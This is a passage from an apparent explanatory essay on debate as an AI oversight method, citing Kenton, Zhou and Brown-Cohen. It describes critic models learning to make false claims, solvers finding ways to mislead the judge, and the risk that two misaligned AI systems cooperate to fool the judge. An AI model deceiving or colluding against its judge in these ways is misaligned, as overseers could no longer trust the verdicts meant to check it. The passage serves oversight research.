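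The best evidence for the objection comes from the critics. Developers added them to expose false claims, but they learned to make false claims of their own. The 150-word limit that fixed the worst of this addressed one known weakness, the judge's preference for long arguments. A more capable critic might still fit a convincing falsehood within the limit.

However, the critic still helped despite its tricks. With the word limit, the judge's verdicts kept most of their correlation with the truth long after the point where verdicts made without a critic had begun to lose theirs. This may be because a critic, unlike a fixed judge, changes as the policy does. When the solver finds a new way to mislead the judge, the critic gets more reward for exposing it. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge's performance stable, so nobody can yet predict how long this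 would last with a stronger policy or a longer run.

Several experiments contradict the objection's further assumption that exploiting an aid is always easier than satisfying it honestly. Kenton and colleagues told some models to give wrong answers and persuade the judge to accept them. During training these models came to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because this was the easier way to win. Zhou's judge became very hard to fool once it had to work out its own answer before judging, at least over a short period of training.

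Debate offers no such guarantee, and it depends on both sides trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that two already misaligned AI systems could cooperate to fool the judge, so they recommend debate for training a system that does not yet do this. They also want to test debate on tasks without a checkable answer, where the verdicts of a stronger AI judge, kept out of the training, would have to be used in place of known correct answers.
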